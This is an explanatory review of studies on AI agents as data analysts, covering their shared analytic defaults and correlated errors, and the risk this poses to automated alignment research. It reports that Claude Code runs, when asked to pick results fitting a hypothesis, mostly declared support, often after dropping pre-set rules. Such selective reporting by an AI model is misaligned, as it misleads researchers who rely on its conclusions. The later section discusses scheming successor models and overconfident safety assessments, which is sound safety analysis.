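The 20 human teams had fitted 342 statistical models in total. The Codex runs fitted 359 and the Claude Code runs fitted 1,058. Claude Code also used a wider range of estimation methods than Codex. It used ordinary linear regression in 70% of its runs and logistic regression, which suits yes-or-no outcomes, also in 70%. Codex used linear regression in 95% of its runs and never used logistic regression.

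To measure how alike the statistical models were, Alizadeh and colleagues recorded which of 174 possible decisions each one included. They compared the models in pairs using the *Jaccard similarity*, the number of decisions both models include divided by the number that at least one includes. If two models include ten decisions each and have seven in common, their similarity is 7/13, or 0.54.

| Pair of statistical models | Median similarity |
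|---|---|
| Two from human teams | about 0.45 |
| Two from Claude Code | about 0.45 |
| Two from Codex | 0.70 |
| One from Claude Code, one from Codex | 0.55 |
| One from a human team, one from Codex | 0.45 |
| One from a human team, one from Claude Code | 0.38 |

By this measure, Claude Code is as varied as the human teams, while Codex is much more uniform. But the two agents are more similar to each other than either is to the humans. A Claude Code model has more in common with a typical Codex model than with another Claude Code model. This could happen if Claude Code's models vary widely around a common centre and Codex's models stay close to it. If so, the two companies' agents have similar default analyses, and Claude Code departs further from them.

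Among the human teams' statistical models, 32% had an exact duplicate within the same group, compared with 35% of Claude Code's and 26% of Codex's. But the agents' duplicates were concentrated in a few large clusters. The largest cluster contained 18 identical models for Claude Code, 17 for Codex and three for the human teams. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute most of the agents' duplicates to robustness checks that reran the same preferred specification.

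The options the agents neglected matter more for bias, and they include two that Borjas and Breznau had linked to the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams. A quarter of the sampled human teams used a country-year multilevel model, but only 5% of Claude Code's runs did and none of Codex's. Fifteen percent of human teams analyzed every available country, compared with 10% of Claude Code runs and 5% of Codex runs. Half of the Claude Code runs used the same 13 countries as a well-known earlier paper, compared with a quarter of the human teams. Each group had only 20 runs or teams, so these percentages are rough (5% is a single run), but both agents used the multilevel model and the full set of countries less often than the human teams did.

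Claude Code also usually included both measures of immigration (the share of residents born abroad and net arrivals) in one regression for its main analysis, so that each coefficient described the effect of one measure while holding the other constant. None of the 342 models built by the sampled humans did this, and Codex normally kept the two measures apart too. Both approaches are defensible, but they estimate different things, and someone who used only Claude Code might never learn that its approach was unusual.

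### Similar averages, different distributions

For most outcomes, the agents' estimates were close to the human ones. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the full distributions of estimates for six survey questions and for a scale combining several of them. They found no significant difference between either agent and the humans on attitudes to jobs, unemployment and income differences. Claude Code's estimates were more tightly bunched than the humans' on housing and health, and Codex's differed from the humans' on old-age support.

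The composite scale was the only case in which both agents differed significantly from the human teams, and they differed in the same direction. The share of estimates below a given value differed from the human share by up to 38 percentage points for Claude Code and 35 for Codex. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that both agents built the scale from a more uniform set of questions, while human teams chose questions according to their own theories. If they are right, the two companies' agents share this default, and adding Codex runs to a set of Claude Code runs would not reveal it.

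Estimates with similar averages can also be distributed differently. Among the human teams' models, 22.1% showed a significant negative effect of immigration and 19.4% showed a significant positive one, an almost even split. For Claude Code, the figures were 19.3% and 3.8%, or about five significant negative results for every positive one.

The agreement on most outcomes may not be independent confirmation. Both agents could search the web during the experiment, and the human project had been public for years, so an agent could have known what earlier researchers found even though Alizadeh and colleagues removed names and titles from the files they provided. Their experiment also covers only one data set, on which the typical effect is close to zero. When most defensible specifications give an answer near zero, an executor can use unusual ones and still get a typical result.

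The agents' written conclusions were less stable than their estimates. One analytic choice was how many significant results would count as support for a hypothesis. Eleven of Claude Code's 20 plans set a rule for this in advance, and none of Codex's did. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked the agents to select the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis, the number of runs that declared support rose from 2 to 18 out of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 5 for Codex. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, so an experimenter who checked only for a shift in the estimates would have missed nearly all of the effect. The Claude Code runs that declared support had usually left out the rule, and only three had loosened one.

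### Choices too small to plan

Agents also make many small decisions when preparing data, and runs of the same system often make them differently. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a task that a junior analyst might do. The models had to combine 12 yearly files of government appointments in New Brunswick, Canada, work out who had been reappointed, and test whether departments that made more appointments had higher reappointment rates. Each model did the task ten times for each combination of two prompt styles and four temperatures, for 480 attempts in all.

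Runs with identical settings often gave different results, even at a temperature of zero, where a model should always produce its most probable next word. The estimates fell into distinct clusters, which Cui and Alexander traced to choices such as how to sort the records, which of two tied records counts as the first appointment, and what to do when a department's name is missing. Most runs found no significant relationship, as a human analyst had, but the estimated slopes varied in size and even in sign.

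This variation did not cancel out. Many of the models' estimates of the reappointment rate matched the human analyst's or came close, but nearly all of those that differed were lower. The human analysis was one person's work and isn't necessarily correct. Still, if random differences in data preparation had no overall direction, about half of the deviations would have been upward. Runs can therefore differ from one another and still share a bias, in this case across models from three companies.

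Alizadeh and colleagues found similar variation in a second experiment, in which agents tried to reproduce 72 published coefficients. Given only a description of the methods, Claude Code matched the sign and significance of 69% of the coefficients and Codex matched 78%, but almost none of their estimates were exactly right. The published paper did not explain some analytic choices, such as how to sort education levels into three categories. Those choices varied between runs, and sample sizes differed by up to about 1,000 respondents. When given the original code, both agents reproduced every coefficient.

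A detailed brief has a similar effect on new analyses. In one test, Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts one human team's documented specification from the red-card project and let them depart from it where they saw a reason to. The AI analysts' estimates clustered around that team's own. The team's undocumented decisions hardly mattered in this case because the documented ones had largely determined the result.

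### Spread across models, prompts and runs

The main experiment by Bertran and colleagues is the largest of the six, with 4,946 runs. Each brief named the exact quantity to estimate, which removed one common source of disagreement, but the analysts still disagreed. On American election survey data, the remaining differences came from the number of control variables, the type of regression, the method for computing standard errors, and whether to pool several elections. On the red-card data, analysts differed on whether to use a logistic or linear model and how to group observations when calculating uncertainty.

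This is good evidence that AI analysts as a population disagree, but weaker evidence about how much repeated runs of one system disagree. The runs used four models (two Claude models and two from Alibaba's Qwen family) and five sets of instructions, some of which told the analyst to look for support. Plots that combine all of these mix differences between models and instructions with differences between runs. About 30 valid runs remained for each combination of data set, model and instruction set. Bertran and colleagues also set the temperature to 1 so that random sampling would add variety, and a laboratory that wanted repeatable results might choose a lower setting. They warn that their AI analysts may share blind spots from their training data.

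Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating one system in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*. They ran GPT-5.2-Codex 100 times on the red-card data, with small changes to the prompt or variable descriptions that should not affect a careful analyst. The agent answered the question on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). For comparison, three data scientists read the 29 human teams' reports and rated them on the same scale.

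The score was above 50, which counts as a yes, in 86% of the agent's analyses and 76% of the human ones. With only 29 human reports, a gap of ten percentage points could easily be chance. The more interesting difference is that the agent's scores formed two tight clusters, around 70 and 40, while the human scores were more evenly spread. A user who ran the agent once would probably get a moderate yes, and occasionally a weak no, but rarely anything in between. Averaging hundreds of runs would give a score in the mid-60s, but that would combine the two clusters and not necessarily be a better estimate of the truth.

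Part of this contrast may come from the scoring. The agent rated its own analysis, but each human score was the average of three readers' ratings. If two readers give a report 70 and the third gives it 40, the average is 60, so averaging can fill the gap between clusters even if the human conclusions also fell into two groups.

### Specifications, options and estimates

The six studies conflict less when we compare the same quantity in each. The number of specifications measures how much work an agent did. The range of options measures how many of the defensible options for each analytic choice the agent used at least sometimes. The spread of estimates measures how far apart the final numbers were.

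| Study and agent | Specifications tried | Range of options | Spread of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and Xiao, Claude Code | One main estimate per question | Narrower than human teams | Comparable to human teams, on different data |
| Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | One main estimate per question | Narrower than human teams | Smaller than human teams |
| Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code | About three times as many as human teams | Wider on estimation methods, narrower on countries | Similar on most outcomes, smaller on some |
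| Alizadeh and colleagues, Codex | About as many as human teams | Narrower on several choices | Similar on most outcomes |

These quantities can vary independently, as the honesty experiment illustrates. Suppose an AI system tests a training method with five prompt wordings, five random seeds and two temperatures, which gives 50 specifications. It counts refusals as "did not lie" in all of them. The measured gains might range from 10 to 14 points, and the system could truthfully report that its result held in all 50 checks. A second executor runs only two specifications but finds that the result depends on how refusals are scored, with a 12-point gain when they count as "did not lie" and an 8-point loss when they are scored the other way.

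Extra specifications can add little, as a study by Alizadeh and colleagues shows. Claude Code ran three times as many specifications as Codex, but choices on the 15 most influential decisions from the human project explained only about 1% of the variation among estimates within a Claude Code run, compared with 22% for Codex.

Even widely spread estimates may not average out to a better answer. The Claude agents in Gao and Xiao's experiment disagreed strongly about trading volume, but averaging their results would not have helped. If 60% of them find a rise of 6.1% and 40% find a fall of 4.6%, the mean is a rise of about 1.8%, which is not the change in either dollar volume or share volume. More runs would only make that figure more precise. The median, a rise of 5.8%, reflects the choice that most of the agents made.

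The range of options is therefore the most useful of these quantities for detecting a shared default, especially when it covers the choices that change the result. It is also the hardest to measure. Gao and Xiao knew that relative changes were missing only because human teams had already used them, and researchers in a new field may have no earlier human analyses to compare against.

### From finished data sets to alignment experiments

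None of the six groups tested agents that had to produce their own data, as the executor of an alignment experiment does. The results still suggest which choices are likely to be the same in every run. When the alternatives were well known and had established names, such as autocorrelation and variance ratios, a given model often strongly favored one. GPT-5.2 usually skipped optional steps that no one had asked for, such as removing outliers. Small decisions that an analyst can't avoid, such as how to break ties, varied more from run to run.

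If the same pattern holds for the honesty experiment, one system's runs would mostly agree on how to score refusals but differ in how they handle badly formatted answers. They might also routinely skip writing a good honesty instruction for the original model, because the brief doesn't require it. The new training method would then look better in every study because it would always be compared with a weak baseline. This is a guess based on finance and survey data. A cheap way to test it would be to give one system the same alignment brief 100 times and record its choices.

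Such an experiment would probably still show more variety than ordinary research. Gao and Xiao's agents could not see one another's work, and Alizadeh and colleagues' agents had no memory of earlier runs. Agents in a real laboratory would often share a code library, notes from previous projects and standard instructions. When Gao and Xiao later showed their agents the five top-rated reports, many switched to the methods in them. A laboratory whose agents start each project by reading its last successful paper would repeat that step with every project.

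## Do different AI models share the same errors?

A laboratory that distrusts one AI system's defaults can run some of its studies with another company's model. How much this helps depends on whether the two models make different errors. Researchers have measured this mostly on questions with known answers, such as exam questions and forecasts of events that have since happened. Analytic choices have no known correct answer, so two models that miss the same chemistry question might still score refusals differently. But known answers let researchers measure how far each model is from the truth and in which direction, which they could not do with the trading or immigration data.

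### What repetition leaves behind

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) collected at least 30 answers to each question from the same model. The researchers changed the random seed each time and, on exam questions, also varied the worked examples preceding the question. They then split the model's error into bias² and variance (the square of the spread), as in the earlier comparison of human teams with one AI system. The bias contains both F and E, and the variance comes from R.

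Suppose two models each answer a four-option question correctly in 30% of runs. The first gives the same wrong answer in all its other runs, while the second spreads its wrong answers evenly over the three wrong options. One of the paper's measures is the Brier score, the squared distance between the answer and the truth. Here a right answer scores 0 and a wrong one scores 2, so both models have an average error of 1.4.

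| | Always the same wrong answer | Scattered wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with the correct answer | 30% | 30% |
| Bias² | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Variance | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Total error | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Most common answer in 1,000 runs | Wrong | Almost certainly right |

A user who ran each model once per question would find them equally reliable. Repetition rescues only the second.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on exam questions, software repairs and safety questionnaires. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Among attempts at the same question, those that ran longer than usual also varied more but were about as accurate. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their remaining errors on easy questions became more systematic, while those on the hardest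 questions became, if anything, more random, though this second trend was noisy.

An alignment experiment is a long task, so variance probably makes up a larger share of its error, and repetition would remove that share. The bias that remains can still be larger than on a short task. On GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions, bias and variance both grew with reasoning length, but variance grew faster. Suppose a short task has a bias² of 0.10 and a variance of 0.05, and a long one has 0.20 and 0.30. The variance share rises from a third to 60%, yet the error that remains after endless repetition doubles. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32, the variance shrank roughly as one over the group size and the bias did not change.

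The paper drew criticism, mostly for its claims about how future AI systems will fail. The blog post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the paper calls the share of error due to variance "incoherence", which misleads readers who take the word in its ordinary sense. A second critique, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the experiments are also consistent with other conclusions. Neither objection affects the split of error into bias and variance, which is standard statistics.

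A bigger problem for alignment research is that Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear targets. They point out that bias can also come from a training objective that differs from what the developers intended. They believe this source was negligible in their tasks but worry that it would dominate where the objective is poorly specified. "Make the model more honest" is such an objective, so bias may be a larger share of the error in alignment studies than in theirs.

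### Two wrong models, one wrong answer

One model's bias would matter less if other models had different biases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option. They ignored questions both got right, because accurate models agree on those whether or not they share biases.

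Among 71 models from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, the average pair gave the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions both missed. Each question had three wrong options, so random picks among them would match a third of the time. Among 349 models from a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random picks.

Kim and colleagues then looked for features that predict agreement. On HuggingFace, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher if the two models came from the same company and 7.6 points higher if they had the same base architecture. On Helm, a shared company added only 2.2 points, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. This is a problem for a laboratory, because the most accurate models, which it would most like to use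 for its studies, also make the most similar errors.

Models from different companies are also not always independent. On the questions that both missed, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. A laboratory that used one to check the other would have learned almost nothing from the check.

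Their third data set is closer to the judgements an analyst makes. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. This task has no definite right answer, so Kim and colleagues treated a human's rating as the truth. The errors of a typical pair of models from different companies correlated at about 0.65, and sharing a company made no clear difference. But both models' errors are measured against the same human rating, so if that rating was too harsh, both models will appear too generous, even if their own ratings are unrelated.

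### Correlations within and across models

Two studies measured error correlation both between copies of one model and between different models. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) used four small open models from different developers (Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM). The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common human misconceptions, and each had one true and one false answer. Errors correlated at 0.68 between copies of one model and at 0.40 between different models. By the effective-number formula, ten copies count as about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models would count as about 2.2.

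Begin and colleagues also had copies of Llama trade in a simulated prediction market, where agents bet on answers and the price serves as the group's forecast. The correlation there was 0.70. The market's accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% as the number of agents increased from 5 to 40, no better than a single agent's.

Copies of a model that never communicate can still have correlated errors, because they face the same questions. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time on half the questions and 90% of the time on the other half. Two runs are independent on any one question, but their errors correlate at 0.64 across all the questions. If the model were always right on the first half and always wrong on the second, the correlation would be 1. A high correlation therefore means that the model is consistent, whether it is consistently wrong on very few questions or on many.

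*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers a different task, Fermi estimation, or making rough guesses at unfamiliar quantities. Among 15 small models, the errors of single estimates correlated at 0.91 within a model and 0.59 between models. At a correlation of 0.59, one estimate from each of thirty models would together carry as much information as 1.65 independent estimates.

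The correlations between larger commercial models look higher still. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and each pair's errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Some of the events happened as early as 2019, so the models may have read about the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as probable leaks because all three models were nearly certain and correct. Removing these questions barely changed the average correlation, from 0.77 to 0.78, but this filter can't catch answers that leaked to only one or two models.

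Spiro's figures probably overstate how alike the models are, for the same reason the résumé ratings do. He defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters write down unrelated numbers, each with a variance of 0.04, and events happen at random half the time, so outcomes have a variance of 0.25. Their errors would still correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86.

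Human forecasters' errors on these questions would also include the outcome, but Spiro's figure of 0.1 to 0.3 for humans comes from earlier work, not from these 568 questions. The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging their forecasts would not remove that error.

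The highest correlations come from a task that resembles data analysis. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) compares models' guesses at regression coefficients, which a statistician could combine with a small data set. The errors of Claude Opus 4.7 correlated at 0.96 and 0.97 with those of two Gemini models, nearly as high as the 0.99 between the two Gemini models. This was partly because the models mistakenly leaned towards each variable's relationship with the outcome on its own, without holding the other variables constant. Removing this component lowered the correlations on real data sets with overlapping variables, but they persisted on a randomised test. The sample is small, with 34 coefficients from four data sets.

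| Source | Task | Copies of one model | Models from different developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | Two-option questions | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Numerical estimates | 0.91 | 0.59 (includes some pairs from one family) |
| Spiro | Yes-or-no forecasts | Not measured | 0.74 to 0.82 |
| *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* | Regression coefficients | Not measured | 0.96 to 0.97 |

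The figures in different rows can't be compared, because each depends on how its questions vary. In the first two rows, switching models clearly reduced the correlation, but even a very large number of different models would count as only 2.5 independent models in the first row and 1.7 in the second.

### Hard questions make models fail together

These correlations don't necessarily mean that the models resemble one another in any deep way. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that agreement is only excessive relative to a baseline, an assumption about how often independent models would agree. (Nikhil Garg also worked on the leaderboard study with Kim.) The simplest baseline uses only the two models' accuracies, p₁ and p₂. Independent models would then both be right or both be wrong with probability

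p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Suppose two models take an exam with 50 easy and 50 hard questions. Each gets 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones right, for an overall accuracy of 60%. On any given question, one model's success has no influence on the other's.

| | Chance that both are right | Chance that both are wrong | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline from overall accuracy | 0.36 | 0.16 | 52% |
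| Easy questions | 0.81 | 0.01 | 82% |
| Hard questions | 0.09 | 0.49 | 58% |
| Whole exam | 0.45 | 0.25 | 70% |

The models agree 18 percentage points more often than the simple baseline predicts, and their errors correlate at 0.375, nearly the 0.40 that Begin and colleagues measured between different models. Here, the correlation comes entirely from the mix of easy and hard questions.

Tempting wrong options can also explain why models pick the same wrong answer. If one wrong option on each question attracts 75% of wrong answers, and the other two attract 15% and 10%, two independent models will agree on 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 59.5% of the questions they both miss. Kim and colleagues found 60% agreement on Helm.

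When Jo and colleagues adjusted the baseline for question difficulty, including how tempting each wrong option is, much of the excess agreement between models disappeared. Some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

But nobody knows in advance how difficult a question is, so Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. In a second experiment, they found almost no excess correlation when they analysed only OpenAI's models from the Helm data, but it appeared as they added other companies' models. A question that every OpenAI model misses looks hard until another company's model answers it correctly. If every model on a leaderboard had the same bias, this method would count the bias as difficulty. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

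Jo and colleagues can't tell whether Helm's models are close to independent or so similar that their similarity is hidden. The HuggingFace evidence is clearer. Those models formed two clusters that corresponded more closely to who had built the models than to which subjects they were good at, and Jo and colleagues conclude that the models have some real excess similarity. They recommend justifying a baseline by theory, repeating the analysis with other reasonable baselines, and investigating any differences.

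*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead builds the baseline for each pair from the remaining models, by estimating how often two of their wrong answers coincide on the same question. This accounts for some wrong answers being more tempting than others, but it too would miss an error that all the models share.

Whether the agreement is "excessive" matters less to someone who wants to average the models' answers. If two models both choose the tempting option, their average is wrong, whatever made them choose it. The baseline matters more for deciding whether to add human analysts. They would help if only AI models choose that option, but not if human experts would choose it too, because the error is then part of F. Neither leaderboard analysis compares the models with human experts on the same questions, so neither can distinguish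 these cases.

### Which causes have researchers tested?

Spiro suggests that models from different developers may fail alike because they are trained on much of the same public text, are fine-tuned on human feedback that pushes them towards similar answers, and have similar architectures. He tests none of these explanations. Shared errors may also come from the tools and prompts that experimenters give to every model.

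Begin and colleagues have the best evidence on fine-tuning. They compared versions of the open model Tulu 3 before and after *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. The error correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the 70-billion-parameter one. In another pair of models that differed only in this step, it rose from 0.18 to 0.64. That increase is exaggerated because the earlier model was right only 54% of the time on two-option questions, so it was mostly guessing and its errors were scattered.

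This experiment measured correlations between copies of the same model, and it establishes that preference training causes a model to become more consistent with itself. It did not test whether such training also makes different companies' models more alike, which a laboratory would need to know before buying a second opinion from another company's model.

A model can also become more accurate as its copies become more correlated. If w is the average share of wrong answers and r is the correlation between copies, the mean squared error that remains after averaging infinitely many copies is w² + r × w(1 − w). Calculated from the published accuracies, this error rose from about 0.25 to 0.29 after preference training for the smaller Tulu model. It fell from about 0.20 to 0.18 for the larger one, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the increase in correlation.

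Raising Llama's sampling temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation between copies from 0.85 to 0.54 and reduced accuracy by about two points. At 1.5, the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped from 71% to 62%. Giving ten agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy.

The evidence on shared components is observational and mixed. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models with the same architecture or company, but such models usually also share training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no distinguishable difference between pairs from one family and other pairs, but it studied only 15 models, so a modest family effect would be hard to detect.

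Experiments on prompts and tools are easier, since anyone can change a prompt. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together. Ali found no such groups when drawing each answer independently, but they appeared when all the questions in one pass through the benchmark shared a random seed or the same worked examples. In the Fermi estimates, some models' runs used different versions of the prompt, and estimates from the same run shared part of their error.

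In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated programming tasks into formal specifications, either twice in the same formal language or once in each of two languages. When both translations were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time with one language and 21.9% with two. On a second benchmark, the figures were 10.1% and 5.7%. Using two languages made matching errors less common, but many remained on the first benchmark.

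None of these studies trained otherwise identical models on different text, so the effect of overlapping training text remains a plausible guess. Copies of Llama with no fine-tuning already had a correlation of 0.36, although that figure again measures one model's consistency with itself.

An alignment laboratory controls the prompts, code libraries and worked examples it gives to models, though it can't change the data its suppliers trained them on. Giving the same prompts, libraries and examples to models from three companies may make their errors more alike.

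### Equal accuracy, different leanings

The exam and forecasting studies leave out most of what an analyst does. *NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) includes more of that work. It gave two agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, raw data from a long-running Alzheimer's study and asked each to judge 36 scientific claims as supported, contradicted or undetermined. The agents had to choose the participants, measurements and statistical models themselves. Each agent judged every claim three times, for a total of 108 judgements per agent. Experts had set the reference answers after examining alternative analyses.

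Both models matched the experts in 79 of 108 judgements, or 73%. Their 29 misses were of different kinds.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Too certain (gave a verdict where the experts gave none) | 18 | 7 |
| Too cautious (gave no verdict where the experts gave one) | 11 | 22 |

Two claims show how this happened. The first was that people with abnormal levels of two proteins, amyloid and tau, progress to dementia faster. Six of 36 such people had progressed to dementia, compared with two of more than 340 people without the abnormal levels. The experts called the claim supported, and so did Claude in all three runs. GPT called it undetermined in all three because there were so few cases, although its own confidence interval excluded a result of no effect.

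The other claim linked the build-up of tau to cognitive decline. The experts called it undetermined because the result held in only 68% of 2,000 repetitions with randomly redrawn participants. GPT's verdict was also "undetermined" in all three runs. Claude's was "supported" in all three, and its justification in one run was that 94% of its alternative analyses were significant. Those analyses all reused the same participants, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it appeared.

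Each model had 29 misses, and the table implies that at most 18 of them can be mistakes the other model also made (seven that were too certain and eleven that were too cautious). Pooled, the two models were too certain 25 times and too cautious 33 times, a more even split than either had alone. Differences like this make a second model useful. Different tools can't explain the difference, because both models worked in the same agent framework with the same library of instructions.

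The evidence is still thin. It covers only two models and three published studies, all on one group of patients. The reference answers also depend on how much evidence the experts required. A stricter panel would have counted some of GPT's caution as correct.

The nearest equivalent in the honesty experiment is the choice of what counts as success. If Claude and GPT kept these tendencies, they would sometimes reach different conclusions about the same modest gain, much as the Claude and Codex agents differed over trading volume.

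## What could a shared default do to a body of alignment research?

A laboratory deciding whether to release a new AI system combines the results of many studies into an *overall safety assessment*, a judgement of how likely the system is to be safe. A default that all the studies share can make this judgement far too confident, even if each study is sound.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, make this argument about a plan for automating alignment research. The four work at the British government's AI Security Institute. Under the plan, copies of the current AI agent do a growing share of the research used to assess whether its successor is safe. Bowkis and colleagues define this assessment as an estimate of the probability that the successor is not *scheming*, or covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the assessment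 is good enough, the developer deploys the successor, which then helps to study the next agent. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming either, so their argument doesn't depend on sabotage.

Bowkis and colleagues describe two ways the assessment could still be wrong. Individual papers could contain errors that reviewers miss, or the papers could all be correct, within their stated uncertainty, and whoever combines them could misjudge how correlated those uncertainties are. Research agents share weights, training data and training pressures, human reviewers share biases, and papers in one field share methods and concepts. Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' shared training to make AI research more correlated than human research, but they argue for this and do not measure it.

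Most fields can correct such errors later, when someone builds on a wrong result and fails. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this, because an over-optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. The argument applies less to current systems because, as they acknowledge, misalignment in today's models is often easy to catch, and developers learn from it. It is strongest for a system whose first serious failure would be catastrophic.

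### Ten papers and one assumption

The main example is a set of ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent is not scheming. All ten assume that one theory of AI behaviour, the persona selection model, is correct. If readers treat the papers as independent, scheming looks unlikely, but if the theory is wrong, the true probability of scheming is much higher.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example in words, and the numbers here are invented to show the size of the effect. Suppose each paper reports one test, which gives a favourable result 90% of the time if the system is safe and 30% of the time if it isn't. A favourable result then multiplies the odds of safety by 0.9/0.3 = 3. Ten independent favourable results multiply them by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Someone who began with even odds would then put the chance that the system is unsafe at about 1 in 59,000.

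Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong. In that case, the tests give a favourable result 90% of the time whether the system is safe or not. The probability of ten favourable results is

- if the system is safe: 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349
- if it is unsafe: 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.000005 + 0.034868, or about 0.035

The ten results now multiply the odds of safety by only 0.349/0.035, or about 10. From even odds, the chance that the system is unsafe is 1 in 11, more than 5,000 times the first estimate.

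For n favourable results and a probability q that the shared assumption is wrong, the factor is

factor = 1 / [q + (1 − q)/3ⁿ]

As n grows, this approaches 1/q and never exceeds it.

| Favourable papers | Independent | 1% chance that a shared assumption is wrong | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 27 | 21 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 243 | 71 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 99.8 | 10.0 |
| 100 | about 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 100 | 10 |

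If there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, papers after the fifth add almost nothing. An eleventh paper would raise the factor from 10 to 30 if it didn't depend on the assumption, but the factor would stay at 10 even after ninety more papers that relied on it. Treating the papers as independent gives roughly the right answer only if the chance that the assumption is wrong is well below 1 in 59,000, and hardly anyone would claim to be that sure of a theory of how AI systems behave.

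The problem would remain even if every author allowed for the 10% doubt. Each would report a factor of 2.5, which is correct for that paper alone. But multiplying the ten factors gives about 9,500 instead of the correct 10, because it counts the same 10% doubt as ten separate doubts.

The results also give little warning, because if the theory is wrong, an unsafe system passes about nine tests in ten, just as a safe system does. Even one unfavourable result among the ten would barely lower the factor.

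An analytic default, such as counting refusals as "did not lie", can take the place of the theory in this example. A shared default may be harder to notice than a shared theory, because authors usually name their theory but may not mention how they scored refusals. A reader who knew about the default could allow for it. Their assessment would rest on weaker evidence, but it wouldn't be overconfident.

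A wrong assumption could also make safe systems look unsafe. This would be harmful, but someone would probably investigate the result, since people tend to check surprising results more carefully, as the job applicants in Ferman and Finamor's study did.

Measuring correlations between pairs of studies won't always reveal the danger. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated. Suppose two studies are independent and each is equally likely to err upwards or downwards, while a third errs upwards exactly when the first two err in the same direction. Any two of these studies are independent, so the formula for the effective number of studies gives three. But the chance that all three err upwards is one in four, twice what it would be if all three were independent.

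A laboratory could avoid some of this by basing its assessment on a few key papers, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that if an agent picks those papers, the assessment depends on the agent's judgement of which ones matter.

### Nine copies of one researcher

How far this applies to existing research depends on who makes which choices. Anthropic has published two studies of *automated alignment researchers*, AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments with little human help. In the earlier one, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for humans who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

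The human researchers chose the problem, the two models, the data and the measure of success, which is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers. This share is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. The agents chose everything else, including which ideas to try, how to test them and when to give up. They worked in separate sandboxes but shared findings and code on a forum.

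Each agent also received a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or thinking about reweighting the data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), this was meant to stop the agents from pursuing nearly identical ideas. Wen and colleagues also ran a team of nine without these starting points, and it soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from labels it produced itself. The team with different starting points recovered 97% of the gap, while the team without them recovered almost three times the human baseline of 23%.

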